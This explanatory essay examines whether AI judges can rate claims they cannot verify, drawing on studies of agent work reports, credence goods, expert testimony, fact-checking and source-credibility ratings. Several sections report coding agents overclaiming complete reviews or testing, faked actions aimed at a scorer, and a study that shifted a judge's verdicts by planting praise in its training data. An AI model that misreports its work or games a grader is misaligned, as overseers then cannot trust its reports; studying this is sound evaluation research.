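# Can AI evaluators reliably judge the credibility of claims they cannot verify?

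## What it means to judge a claim without checking it

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or accepts the statements or work of people or other models. Developers use AI judges to grade benchmark answers, label data and supply the reward when they train new models. Ordinary users rely on the same ability when they ask a chatbot whether to believe a news story or a seller's description. Sometimes the judge can verify a claim, which means establishing whether it is true from direct evidence, such as by running the code or reading the cited record. Often it cannot, and makes a credibility judgment instead. This is an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, based on indirect signs, or cues, such as the source's name, a citation or a confident tone.

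A coding agent is an AI model that edits files and runs commands for long stretches with little supervision. Suppose one finishes a job and reports, "I tested this thoroughly," and a second model has to score the work from that report alone. The report is some evidence of testing, since agents that have tested their work tend to say so. But an agent that has tested nothing can write the same sentence, and the more often that happens, the weaker the evidence is.

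AI agents often leave part of a review undone without saying so. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6, to review sets of files, then checked each agent's action log to see which files it had opened. A file counted as opened if the log contained a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behavior, so these rates do not carry over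 to agent work in general.

The figure for everyday work is lower. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Few of the cases they describe are entirely made up. In one, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong place, and it delivered the change where the user wanted it only after the user questioned the report. A judge looking for signs of diligence would have found plenty, because the agent really had passed the tests and pushed the result.

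### Four kinds of access

How a judge should treat the claim "I tested this thoroughly" depends on what it has access to. If it has the code and can run it, it can repeat the tests itself. If it has the agent's log, it can check the claim against the log, but its answer is only as reliable as the log. Logs are usually reliable, but not always. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which agents expected the scorer to read their records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked actions.

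In other cases the evidence could be obtained, but doing so is impractical. The tests might take a week on a hundred machines, and the judge might have ten thousand reports to score by morning. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, give a medical example: some diagnoses require an invasive procedure, which makes a second opinion prohibitively costly. Sometimes nothing would settle the matter. The agent's workspace may be gone with no surviving log, or the dispute may be about the word "thoroughly," when the user and the agent never agreed on a standard for it.

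The same sentence can fall under any of these descriptions, depending on who is judging. An unverifiable claim is therefore one that a given judge cannot check with the knowledge, tools and time it has, though another judge might check it easily. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" when its truth is inaccessible to the person hearing it. His example is a prediction that the sun will be eclipsed over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. This is esoteric for ordinary people in the year 2000, but anyone in the street in Santa Fe on the predicted day can check it by looking up.

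Giving an AI judge a search tool or access to the files changes which claims it can verify, so a finding about a judge that saw only a report does not transfer to a judge that also saw the log. To score a judge on claims it cannot check, researchers need to know the right answers themselves, so they use claims that somebody can verify and withhold the evidence from the judge. These experiments exclude claims that nobody can verify, so any conclusion about those claims is an extrapolation.

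### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists have studied the same problem in consumer purchases. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search qualities, which a buyer can evaluate before the purchase, from experience qualities, which the buyer learns only afterward. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which "cannot be evaluated in normal use." *Credence Services* (Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014) gives the example of a restaurant meal, which has all three. The diner knows the price before ordering and the taste after eating, but even then cannot tell whether the ingredients were organic. Economists classify a whole product by its most important quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of search goods and wine as an example of an experience good. Car repair and medical treatment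 are the standard examples of credence goods.

A quality claim is a statement that something is good, often with no fact attached that anyone could check. How hard it is to judge depends on the quality. A laptop's lightness is a search quality, which a buyer can check before buying, and its keyboard's comfort is an experience quality, which a buyer can check by using it. Its security against intruders is a credence quality for most owners, who can't check it for as long as they own the laptop. An AI judge that can only read text, such as the product page, will never type on the keyboard, so experience qualities become credence qualities for it. A judge that can install and run a piece of software can check some of that software's experience qualities.

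The garage also shows what a partial check does. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) starts from the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. A customer who pays only if the car runs but cannot see the work can be overcharged, because the mechanic can make a small repair and bill for a large one. Confirming that the part came out prevents that fraud. But a customer who still cannot tell whether the part was faulty can be overtreated, meaning sold a real repair that the car did not need. The check moves the dishonesty to something the customer still cannot see. The 225 passing tests are a similar case, though with no sign of intent, because a judge who could confirm the tests would still have missed the failed delivery.

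How much the credence problem matters depends on who is asking. A patient with medical training may not face it at all. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative.

Human buyers seem to know some of this about themselves. In their first experiment, Lantzy and colleagues found that people rated claims about credence qualities in online reviews as less credible than claims about experience qualities. An earlier test by other researchers, using advertisements, found no significant difference, possibly because of a flaw in its design. An AI judge should at least give less weight to a claim when its author was in no position to know whether it was true, however warmly the author states it.

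### The novice and the two experts

If the judge cannot assess the claim, it can try to assess whoever makes it. In Goldman's classic version of this problem, a novice hears two experts contradict each other on a question in their field. The novice has no opinions in that field, or none they would trust enough to decide between the experts, and has no time to become an expert. Goldman asks whether the novice can still be justified in believing one expert more than the other. John Hardwig, another philosopher, had described a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind. Goldman thinks the novice does have evidence to use, and lists five kinds.

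The experts' own arguments come first on the list. Novices can rarely check the premises, which are mostly esoteric, or judge how strongly they support the conclusion, but they can sometimes see who is winning. If one expert answers every point the rival raises and the rival answers none in return, that is an inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more. Research on debate, in which two models argue against each other before a judge, rests partly on the hope that judges can use such signs. Goldman warns against relying on them too heavily, because quick, smooth replies can reflect coaching as easily as mastery of the subject. He credits the legal scholar Scott Brewer with observing that demeanor is an especially poor guide where there is a market for it.

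Agreement among other experts looks like stronger evidence, and Goldman uses probability to show when it is. The strength of an expert's endorsement as evidence depends on how likely the endorsement is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the first expert would endorse the hypothesis 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 2, so a novice who began at even odds should move to a probability of two thirds. If a second, equally reliable expert independently endorses the hypothesis, the odds double again and the probability rises to four fifths.

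Now suppose the second expert is a disciple who repeats whatever the first one says. Once the first expert endorses the hypothesis, the disciple is certain to endorse it too, whether it is true or false, so the second ratio is 1 and the novice should stay at two thirds. A less faithful follower who concurs 80% of the time regardless of the truth also contributes a ratio of 1. Another expert's agreement adds weight only if, given what the earlier experts said, it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no evidence about whether the experts are independent may presume that they are and count how many agree. Goldman rejects this because people who work in one field often take their views from the same third parties.

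Goldman also lists credentials and the appraisals of people who rate experts as evidence of expertise. He treats these as a form of agreement too, because a degree certifies that established people in the field found the candidate's methods and beliefs acceptable. If so, they have the same weakness as agreement among disciples, who may share a view only because their teacher holds it.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies paid for by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to spot because it produces no disagreement. An agent describing its own work is an interested party in a fairly literal sense. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's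 false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

The remaining evidence is the expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best a novice can get. A novice can assess part of it without knowing the field, because anyone can later check some predictions that only experts could evaluate when they were made, such as the date of an eclipse. An expert who is repeatedly right has earned some trust on questions that are still open. An AI judge can use this evidence only if someone keeps the record and shows it to the judge.

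Goldman presents this as exploratory and does not claim to have defeated the skeptic. A later critique, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, says a novice can assess either the issue itself or the reliability of those who testify, and agrees with Goldman that the first option is extremely unpromising. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero considers cases where the novice has no good reason to trust the experts' sincerity, because any of them may have a bias or an interest that conflicts with the novice's. Guerrero calls this strategic expertise and suspects that it is the usual situation. It is also the relevant one for AI judges, whose verdicts decide what sells, what passes review or which behavior training reinforces. A language model is trained on text about many subjects and is seldom a complete novice, but when an agent claims to have run a particular test, the model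 has no more information about whether it did than anyone else who was not there.

### When bad sources copy the cue

Goldman's ratio also gives a way to see what strategy does to a cue. Suppose that half of all sources are good and half are bad, that 80% of the good ones show some cue, such as a detailed list of tests performed, and that 20% of the bad ones show it too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a source is good, given the cue, is

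(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A judge that learns this weighting is doing its job. Then word gets round that lists of tests win approval, and bad sources begin to add them, until 80% of the bad sources show the cue as well. The calculation becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5.

The cue now carries no information. A judge that keeps its old weighting still gives sources with the cue an 80% chance of being good, which is 30 percentage points too high. It is also unfair to sources without the cue, because it gives them a 20% chance when the true figure has risen to 50%.

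| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources that show the cue | 80% | 80% |
| Bad sources that show the cue | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that a source with the cue is good | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that a source without the cue is good | 20% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a judge that accepts whatever shows the cue | 80% | 50% |
| Bad sources that this judge accepts | 20% | 80% |

A cue that only some bad sources copy is less informative but still useful. If 50% of bad sources show the cue, the right estimate is about 62%. When a cue stops being informative, a judge should fall back to the base rate, meaning how common good sources were to begin with, which is not always even odds. In Yang and colleagues' sample, about 63% of reports contained no unfaithful claim that the annotators could identify. Starting from that rate, a cue as informative as the one in the left-hand column would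 raise the estimate to 87%, and a fully copied cue would leave it at 63%.

The judge applies the same rule in both columns of the table. A test on data collected before the copying would have scored it at 80% without showing how copying would affect the judge's accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary data does not measure resistance to manipulation. Predicting that resistance requires knowing how hard the judge's cues are to fake, which an ordinary test set does not record.

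Some cues are harder to copy because copying them defeats the purpose, an idea related to what economists call costly signals. An admission of failure may be one such cue. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or modify other agents, compared the builders' reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. That sample is small enough to be compatible with a true error rate as high as about 13%. The agents also had little to gain by confessing. If judges began to reward candor, an agent could easily add a confession of some minor shortcoming to a bad report.

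### How AI judges are run and scored

An AI judge can assess one item at a time (pointwise), compare two (pairwise) or rank several (listwise), a distinction that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) draws from an earlier survey. The prompt may include a reference answer, but an unverifiable claim has none. The judge returns a score, a ranking or a label, sometimes with an explanation. Some designers pool several models into a jury, but like Goldman's disciples, models that share training data may share their mistakes.

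The format of the judgment limits what an experiment can find out. A pairwise judge has to prefer one of two reports even if both are false, so its results show whether it can rank reports but not which ones it would accept. Formats also differ between studies. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* that some systems assign a label, such as high or low credibility, and others a number, with no standard scale for either.

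Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can make a judge look better than it is when most claims are faithful. As a baseline for their own detector, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and the records of the work, and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It flagged 59.71% of the unfaithful claims and accepted 95.83% of the faithful ones. The published rates imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful, which puts overall accuracy near 88%. A judge that accepted every claim without reading it would have scored about 79%.

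The false acceptance rate, the share of false or bad items that a judge accepts as true or good, is more revealing. If silence counts as acceptance, the baseline's rate was about 40%. The team's own detector used the same model but gave it a list of the ways such reports go wrong. Its rate was about 13%, and it also raised fewer false alarms. Both had access to the records, which makes a claim checkable, but a judge can still fail to check it well. A judge that sees only the report has less evidence to use.

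If the judge states probabilities, we can also measure its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the claims it rates 80% likely should be true, but only 50% are after the copying in the worked example. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a judge that gave every claim the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which claims to doubt.

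A judge may also abstain, answering that the available information does not settle the claim. This is the correct answer for many unverifiable claims, but many tests give no credit for it. Abstention should be assessed alongside the share of claims the judge did decide, since a judge that always abstains never accepts anything false. Yang and colleagues left claims unresolved when the records could not establish the facts, as careful annotators should, and then excluded those claims when scoring the detectors. The choice is reasonable for their purpose, but their figures therefore don't measure how a model behaves when the correct answer is "can't tell."

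Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish reliability, which random error reduces, from validity, which systematic error reduces, and find that researchers have paid much more attention to reliability. A judge misled by a copied cue may return the same wrong verdict every time. Agreement with human raters is also weak evidence that a judge is right when the raters cannot check the claim either. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier work in which assertive wording made answers seem more factual to people without making them more accurate.

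To test whether a judge relies on a particular cue, experimenters change that cue and hold everything else fixed. For example, they show the judge two reports that are identical except that one includes a sentence about thorough testing, and record how far the score moves or how often the verdict flips. The work behind both reports is the same, so the added sentence explains any difference beyond random variation, which repeated runs can estimate. The size of the shift shows how much an author could gain by adding the sentence. The shift can be reasonable, because a judge should respond to a cue that honest sources use much more than dishonest ones, and it cannot know that an experimenter added the cue. Whether the judge was wrong to respond depends on how difficult or risky it is for a bad source to add the same sentence.

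## How accurate models are when they rely on what they already know

A model with no search tool or documents can still compare a claim with what it learned in training. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training text well, and facts that many documents repeat influence those predictions. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as estimating the probability that a claim is correct, as a score between 0 and 1, from the claim's wording alone. For the paper's example, a sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, a score of 0.98 would be reasonable.

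A researcher can ask a model to score a claim's credibility. With access to the model's workings, the researcher can also measure the probability the model assigns to the claim's words, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activity as it reads them. In tests on nine datasets and three models, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that methods using internal activity generally beat those using word probabilities. They cite earlier work in which simple classifiers trained on internal activity separated true statements from false ones with 60–80% accuracy. They also cite work suggesting that a model may encode the right answer internally while writing a wrong one. A written verdict can therefore leave out correct information encoded in the model. The studies below all use written verdicts, as most users do.

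What this memory is worth depends on how well the training text covered the matter. Suppose that half of all claims of some kind are true, that a true one leaves a trace in training with probability c, and that a false one leaves none. If the judge finds no trace, the probability that the claim is true is

0.5(1 − c) / (0.5(1 − c) + 0.5) = (1 − c) / (2 − c).

A large earthquake in a capital city, years before the training data ends, would almost certainly have left a trace in that data. If the chance of a trace, c, is 0.9, finding none lowers the probability that the earthquake happened from 50% to 9%. For a vote in a village council, c might be 0.1, and the probability only falls to 47%. For an agent's statement that it ran certain tests this morning, c is zero, so the judge has only the base rate to go on. The formula is too optimistic in one respect, because popular falsehoods also leave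 traces when people repeat them.

Even public information can have a c close to zero. For *CLAIMDB*, Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) generated claims that summarize large public databases, such as a list of the five California cities with the lowest school enrollment. A third of the claims were true, a third were false, and a third were impossible to settle from the database. GPT-5 mini labeled 36.7% of them correctly from memory, when guessing would have scored 33%. Once it could query the database, it scored 82.7%. Although the records were public, few people are likely to have written out these particular totals.

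### Political claims on a six-point scale

Models should do better from memory on political claims, because newspapers and fact-checkers write about them at length. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, rated between 2007 and October 2024. PolitiFact uses six labels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false, and "pants on fire" for claims that are both false and ridiculous. The models received each claim and the name of whoever made it, and had to predict the label or answer "not enough information."

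The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1, three sizes of Llama 3.2, four versions of Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini along with their search-enabled versions, o1, and o3-mini. They tested each model first on the claim alone, with built-in web search if the model had it, and then with summaries of PolitiFact articles added. The table gives the share of labels that each of six models got right without web search. The last column shows their results when given six summaries.

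| Model | Claim alone | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | not available | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | not available | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% |
| o1 | 42% | not available | 87% |

PolitiFact had rated 1,931 of the 6,137 claims "false," so always answering "false" would have been right 31% of the time. In the first column of the table, only o1 clearly beats that. Going by its published error rates, the smallest Llama model labeled about 70% of all claims "mostly false" and almost never answered "true." Models built to reason at length before answering did only slightly better overall than standard ones.

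The six-point scale is a harsh test, however, because it penalizes a model for calling a ridiculous falsehood merely "false", an error that would matter to almost nobody. Even GPT-4o with both web search and summaries, the best performer in the study, found only 64% of the "pants on fire" claims. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% on PolitiFact claims when the labels were reduced to true and false. The low scores therefore show that models could not reproduce PolitiFact's grades from memory, but we can infer much less from them about how often a model would mistake a false claim for a true one.

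Web search nearly tripled GPT-4o's accuracy, but much of that gain may have come from finding PolitiFact's published rating. In 46% of its responses, GPT-4o linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. Finding an existing rating is a good way to help a user, but it doesn't show how the model would do on a claim that no fact-checker has reached yet. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse with search than without it, and provided a link in only 14 of its responses. The sources the GPT models cited leaned left, judging by their audiences, though Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly 99% were "generally credible" according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

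The last column needs even more care because the researchers supplied GPT-3.5 summaries of PolitiFact's articles, each ending with PolitiFact's verdict. The six summaries supplied for each claim included the right one 98% of the time. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information and reason over it well enough. The first part seems right, but a model could score well here by copying the verdict, so we cannot tell from the experiment how well it would have weighed the evidence without one.

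All 15 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger. The newer models probably remember more of PolitiFact's archive, but we can't tell how much more from these results. The study also didn't test breaking news, where models have no published answer to remember or find. The researchers expect models to do worse there.

### Ratings of news outlets

Someone who cannot check a story may ask whether the outlet is credible, and a model can also answer that from memory. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave models only an outlet's web address and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1. The models could also reply that they did not know the site. The current version of the study covers 7,523 outlets and nine models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, o1-mini, three sizes of Llama 3.1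 and two Gemini models. The study compares their ratings with a list that combines six sets of expert ratings.

All nine models rated 3,077 of the outlets. For these outlets, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings. The average correlation between the models and the experts was only 0.50. GPT-3.5, an older model tested for comparison, also reached 0.50, so several generations of development had not brought the models' ratings closer to the experts'.

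Averaging the rankings of several models would not help much. If n models each correlate r with the experts and ρ with one another, their average ranking correlates r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) with the experts. For nine models at these values, that is about 0.55. Most of the models' agreement with one another comes from something other than their agreement with the experts. If they shared only what they have in common with the experts, ρ would be 0.25 and the average would correlate 0.87 with the experts.

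Some of the models' background knowledge is wrong. The address aldf.com belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, but five of the nine models identified it as the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org. Taking the majority answer would not have corrected the error.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, had six models read each outlet's homepage and give a simpler verdict, reliable or unreliable. They compared the answers for 2,286 sites with NewsGuard's ratings. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B. They rated as reliable between 3% and 15% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They were much less dependable on the sites it considers reliable, of which GPT-4o mini rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

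The models often agreed more than 90% of the time with a second set of ratings, from Media Bias/Fact Check, on sites of low or high credibility. But they disagreed with the raters and with one another on sites of medium credibility, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of those sites unreliable. A high overall score can therefore come mostly from sites whose credibility few people would need help judging.

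#### Political skew

Both studies found that the errors lean in one direction. When Yang and Menczer told models to answer as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican, the models favored outlets that suited the role. With no role, their ratings were closest to the Independent's, then to the Democrat's, and furthest from the Republican's. Ratings given as an Independent were also closer to the experts' than ratings given with no role, which suggests that the default can be improved.

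Loru and colleagues found that, among outlets NewsGuard considers reliable, models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than center or left-leaning ones. They doubt that this reflects a political preference. They think the training text probably contains many documents in which extremist rhetoric and misinformation occur together, so the models also wrongly flag legitimate conservative journalism that uses some of the same words. That explanation seems plausible to me, but a filter that relied on these models would still suppress reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable ones.

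#### Whether models use the criteria that people use

NewsGuard's raters follow a written procedure that covers editorial standards, transparency and factual accuracy, but a model can match their verdicts without following a similar procedure. When Loru and colleagues gave models only the web addresses instead of the homepages, Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. (F1 combines the share of sites in a class that a model finds with the share of its picks that are right.) The models could produce most of their verdicts without reading the site, so those verdicts probably rest on reputation. A reputation can be well earned but out of date, for example when a good newspaper has recently changed owners.

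The researchers also asked the models for keywords explaining each verdict. The models gave terms such as "local news" and "evidence-based" for reliable sites and politicians' names for unreliable ones. These keywords are weaker evidence, because a model can write a fitting explanation for a verdict it reached another way. In a further experiment, people and models assessed outlets using the same procedure but prioritized different criteria, none of which had much to do with checking facts. According to Sapienza University of Rome's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, people relied on rhetorical, stylistic and emotional criteria, while models relied on structural traces and words associated with reputation or ideology.

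#### What agreement with experts can show

A model may agree with expert raters because both are tracking how reliable an outlet is, because the model is repeating the raters' published verdicts that it read during training, or because they share a bias. A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. The different expert lists agree closely with one another, which rules out much individual carelessness but not a bias common to the profession.

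The same problem affects the finding of political skew, because both studies measure it relative to the experts. If the experts are too hard on right-leaning outlets, the models, which are harder still, are further from the truth than the figures suggest. If the experts are too lenient, the models may be correcting them. A better test would use outcomes that people of any politics can check, such as how many of an outlet's factual reports later turned out to be wrong. Disagreement is also easier to interpret in particular cases. For example, readers don't have to trust NewsGuard to see that the owner of aldf.com is not an animal charity.

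### When the judge already believes the conclusion

A judge's memory can also distort how it assesses an argument. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek v3.2, to rate how persuasive short texts were on a scale from 1 to 7. Some texts were assertions with no supporting argument, in pairs that differed only in whether they affirmed or denied a claim. In one pair, the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 scored 1 and the claim that it cannot scored 6. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither offers any reason to believe it.

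Every model gave higher scores to assertions that fit its training, by as much as 3.4 points. For harmful claims under the plainest instructions, the gap was 2.51 points for DeepSeek v3.2, 1.57 for GPT-4o mini and 0.78 for Qwen3-4B. Bare assertions that fit the models' training scored 6 or 7, while well-made arguments for the other side scored 1 or 2. The researchers tried four versions of the instructions, including one that told the models to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement, and none removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation.

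When models scored bare assertions 5 or more, they correctly noted in 88% of their explanations that the text offered no evidence, but still justified a score that was too high, often by saying that the statement was generally accepted. They invented specific evidence in only about 1% of the explanations.

#### The case for letting beliefs count

A judge should use what it knows, and the models in these tests were mostly right about bleach and similar matters. Suppose the odds against a claim are 999 to 1, and a clever argument for it is ten times more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. Given the argument, the odds are still about 100 to 1 against, so the judge should reject the claim however well someone argues for it. If it accepted every good argument, anyone who argued well could mislead it.

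The reply succeeds for judgments of truth, but Zahraei and colleagues asked about persuasiveness, and the difference matters if anyone uses the score to measure evidence. Suppose a judge is already 90% sure of a claim, which is odds of 9 to 1, and then reads a bare assertion of it that carries no information. The judge should stay at 90%. If it instead reports that the assertion is strong evidence, worth another factor of nine, and someone combines that report with the same prior, they count the judge's opinion twice and get odds of 81 to 1, or nearly 99% confidence.

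In one study, GPT-4o mini scored a well-written essay 2.76 points lower when the essay reached a harmful conclusion, although the structure was identical. Gemma 2 9B took off 3.40 points and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.24, so the effect varies greatly among models.

To test whether the models were simply tracking the truth, the researchers invented a person and trained OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, on 1,002 documents praising him. The model's persuasiveness score for a bare statement that he was honest rose from 1 to 6, and its score for one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. These were extreme cases; the average shifts were a little over one point. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. Because the person didn't exist, the documents alone must have moved the scores. The result shows that a model's beliefs can affect its verdicts even when those beliefs are unfounded,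 though it doesn't show that models' ordinary beliefs are unfounded. It also shows that someone who can influence the training data can influence the verdicts.

#### Where the reply fails

The accuracy of a model's prior depends on the information behind it, which can become outdated. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) lists recent events that were missing from particular models' knowledge. For example, Myanmar's military government formally ended a four-year state of emergency on July 31, 2025. This event was missing from the knowledge of all six models listed for it, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their training text would have described the emergency as continuing, so a true report of its end would contradict that text. Newer models' training will cover the event, but they will have the same problem with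 events after their own training.

An AI judge can't learn private facts from its training, such as whether a seller shipped a parcel on Tuesday or an agent opened a particular file. It should use any information it has about how often such statements are true in general. But the fact that a statement sounds plausible is not further evidence that it is true, since false reports of this kind usually describe ordinary events too.

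The third case is the judge's own mistakes, which it cannot distinguish from its knowledge. A model that has confused the Lyme disease charity with the animal charity should correct itself when it reads the site's own description, but it is uncertain whether it would. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models authoritative documents that supported claims the models had learned to reject. On misinformation, Gemma 2 9B overrode the document in 90% of cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 89%, GPT-4o mini in 39% and OLMo-3 7B in 19%. Overriding the document may be sensible when the claim is false, but the worry is that a model cannot limit this to cases where its own belief is right. If a second model with the same mistaken belief wrote the claim, the judge will not notice the error.

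### Claims that the evidence leaves open

A model should abstain when it doesn't know the answer and the evidence is thin. In the PolitiFact study, DeVerna and colleagues gave models that option in every prompt, but the models used it badly. The researchers counted a claim as answerable if the matching article was among the summaries supplied, and unanswerable otherwise. Only about 3% of claims were unanswerable. The models rated about 90% of claims, but they often gave a rating when the article was missing and abstained when it was there. This standard is rough, since a model might know the answer without the article. However, models abstained nearly twice as often on "pants on fire" claims, for which the matching article was missing more often, so they may respond to missing evidence to some extent.

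*CLAIMDB* is a better test of this because a third of its test claims cannot be settled from the database. Some are about things the database does not record, some are about what would have happened in other circumstances, and some are opinions. One opinion is that a particular town provides the most nurturing learning environment, which is a quality claim in the sense used here. Theologitis and colleagues let 30 models query the databases and then label each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough information. Six of the results show the range.

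| Model | Unsettled claims on which it abstained | Abstentions that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 98% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 96% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 68% | 45% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 98% | 35% | 37% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost always right when it abstained, but it failed to abstain on about a third of the claims it should have left open. Qwen3 1.7B abstained on nearly everything, including most of the claims the data could settle. Gemini 3 Flash abstained on fewer of the unsettled claims than its predecessor, even though its overall accuracy was slightly higher. These are all small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 wrote the claims, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger models or to claims people make.

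Larger size seems to help in some settings. Yang and Menczer found that, among models from the same company, the larger ones more often declined to rate unfamiliar outlets, while the smaller ones made more errors.

The more often a model guesses when it does not know, the less its answers can be trusted. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. On the remaining 40%, one guesses wrongly 60% of the time and otherwise declines to answer, while the other guesses wrongly only 5% of the time. About 29% of the answers the first model gives are wrong (24 of every 84), compared with about 3% for the second (2 of every 62).

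## Source names, credentials and agreement among sources

Like Goldman's novice, a language model with no evidence and no relevant knowledge can still consider who is making a claim and how many others agree. But the model often sees only a name next to some text, and the name could be false. Researchers test how much the name matters by changing it while keeping the text the same.

### Official sources, experts and dates

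In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) made 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and companies. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible, so that models had no reason other than the source to prefer either one. Each model first chose between the two versions with no source given. The researchers then added an invented source to each table and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

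Researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families of 2024 and 2025. Overall, the models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. The models also favored newspapers with a large circulation and accounts with many followers over less popular ones. Academic titles made surprisingly little difference.

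Since the agencies and newspapers did not exist, the models must have been responding to the type of source. This is often sensible, because a civil registry is more likely than a stranger on social media to have someone's birth date right. But the facts were also invented, so there was no correct answer, and the experiment can't show whether the preference makes the models more accurate. Most models also seemed to pick an answer too readily. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered," nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13%, even with sources shown.

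Models' statements about which sources they trust don't reliably predict how they will use those sources. Schuster and colleagues compared the two for 15 pairs of source types in each of 13 models, 195 cases in all. In 139 cases, the model stated a stronger preference than its behavior showed, but in the same direction. In 38, it stated the opposite preference.

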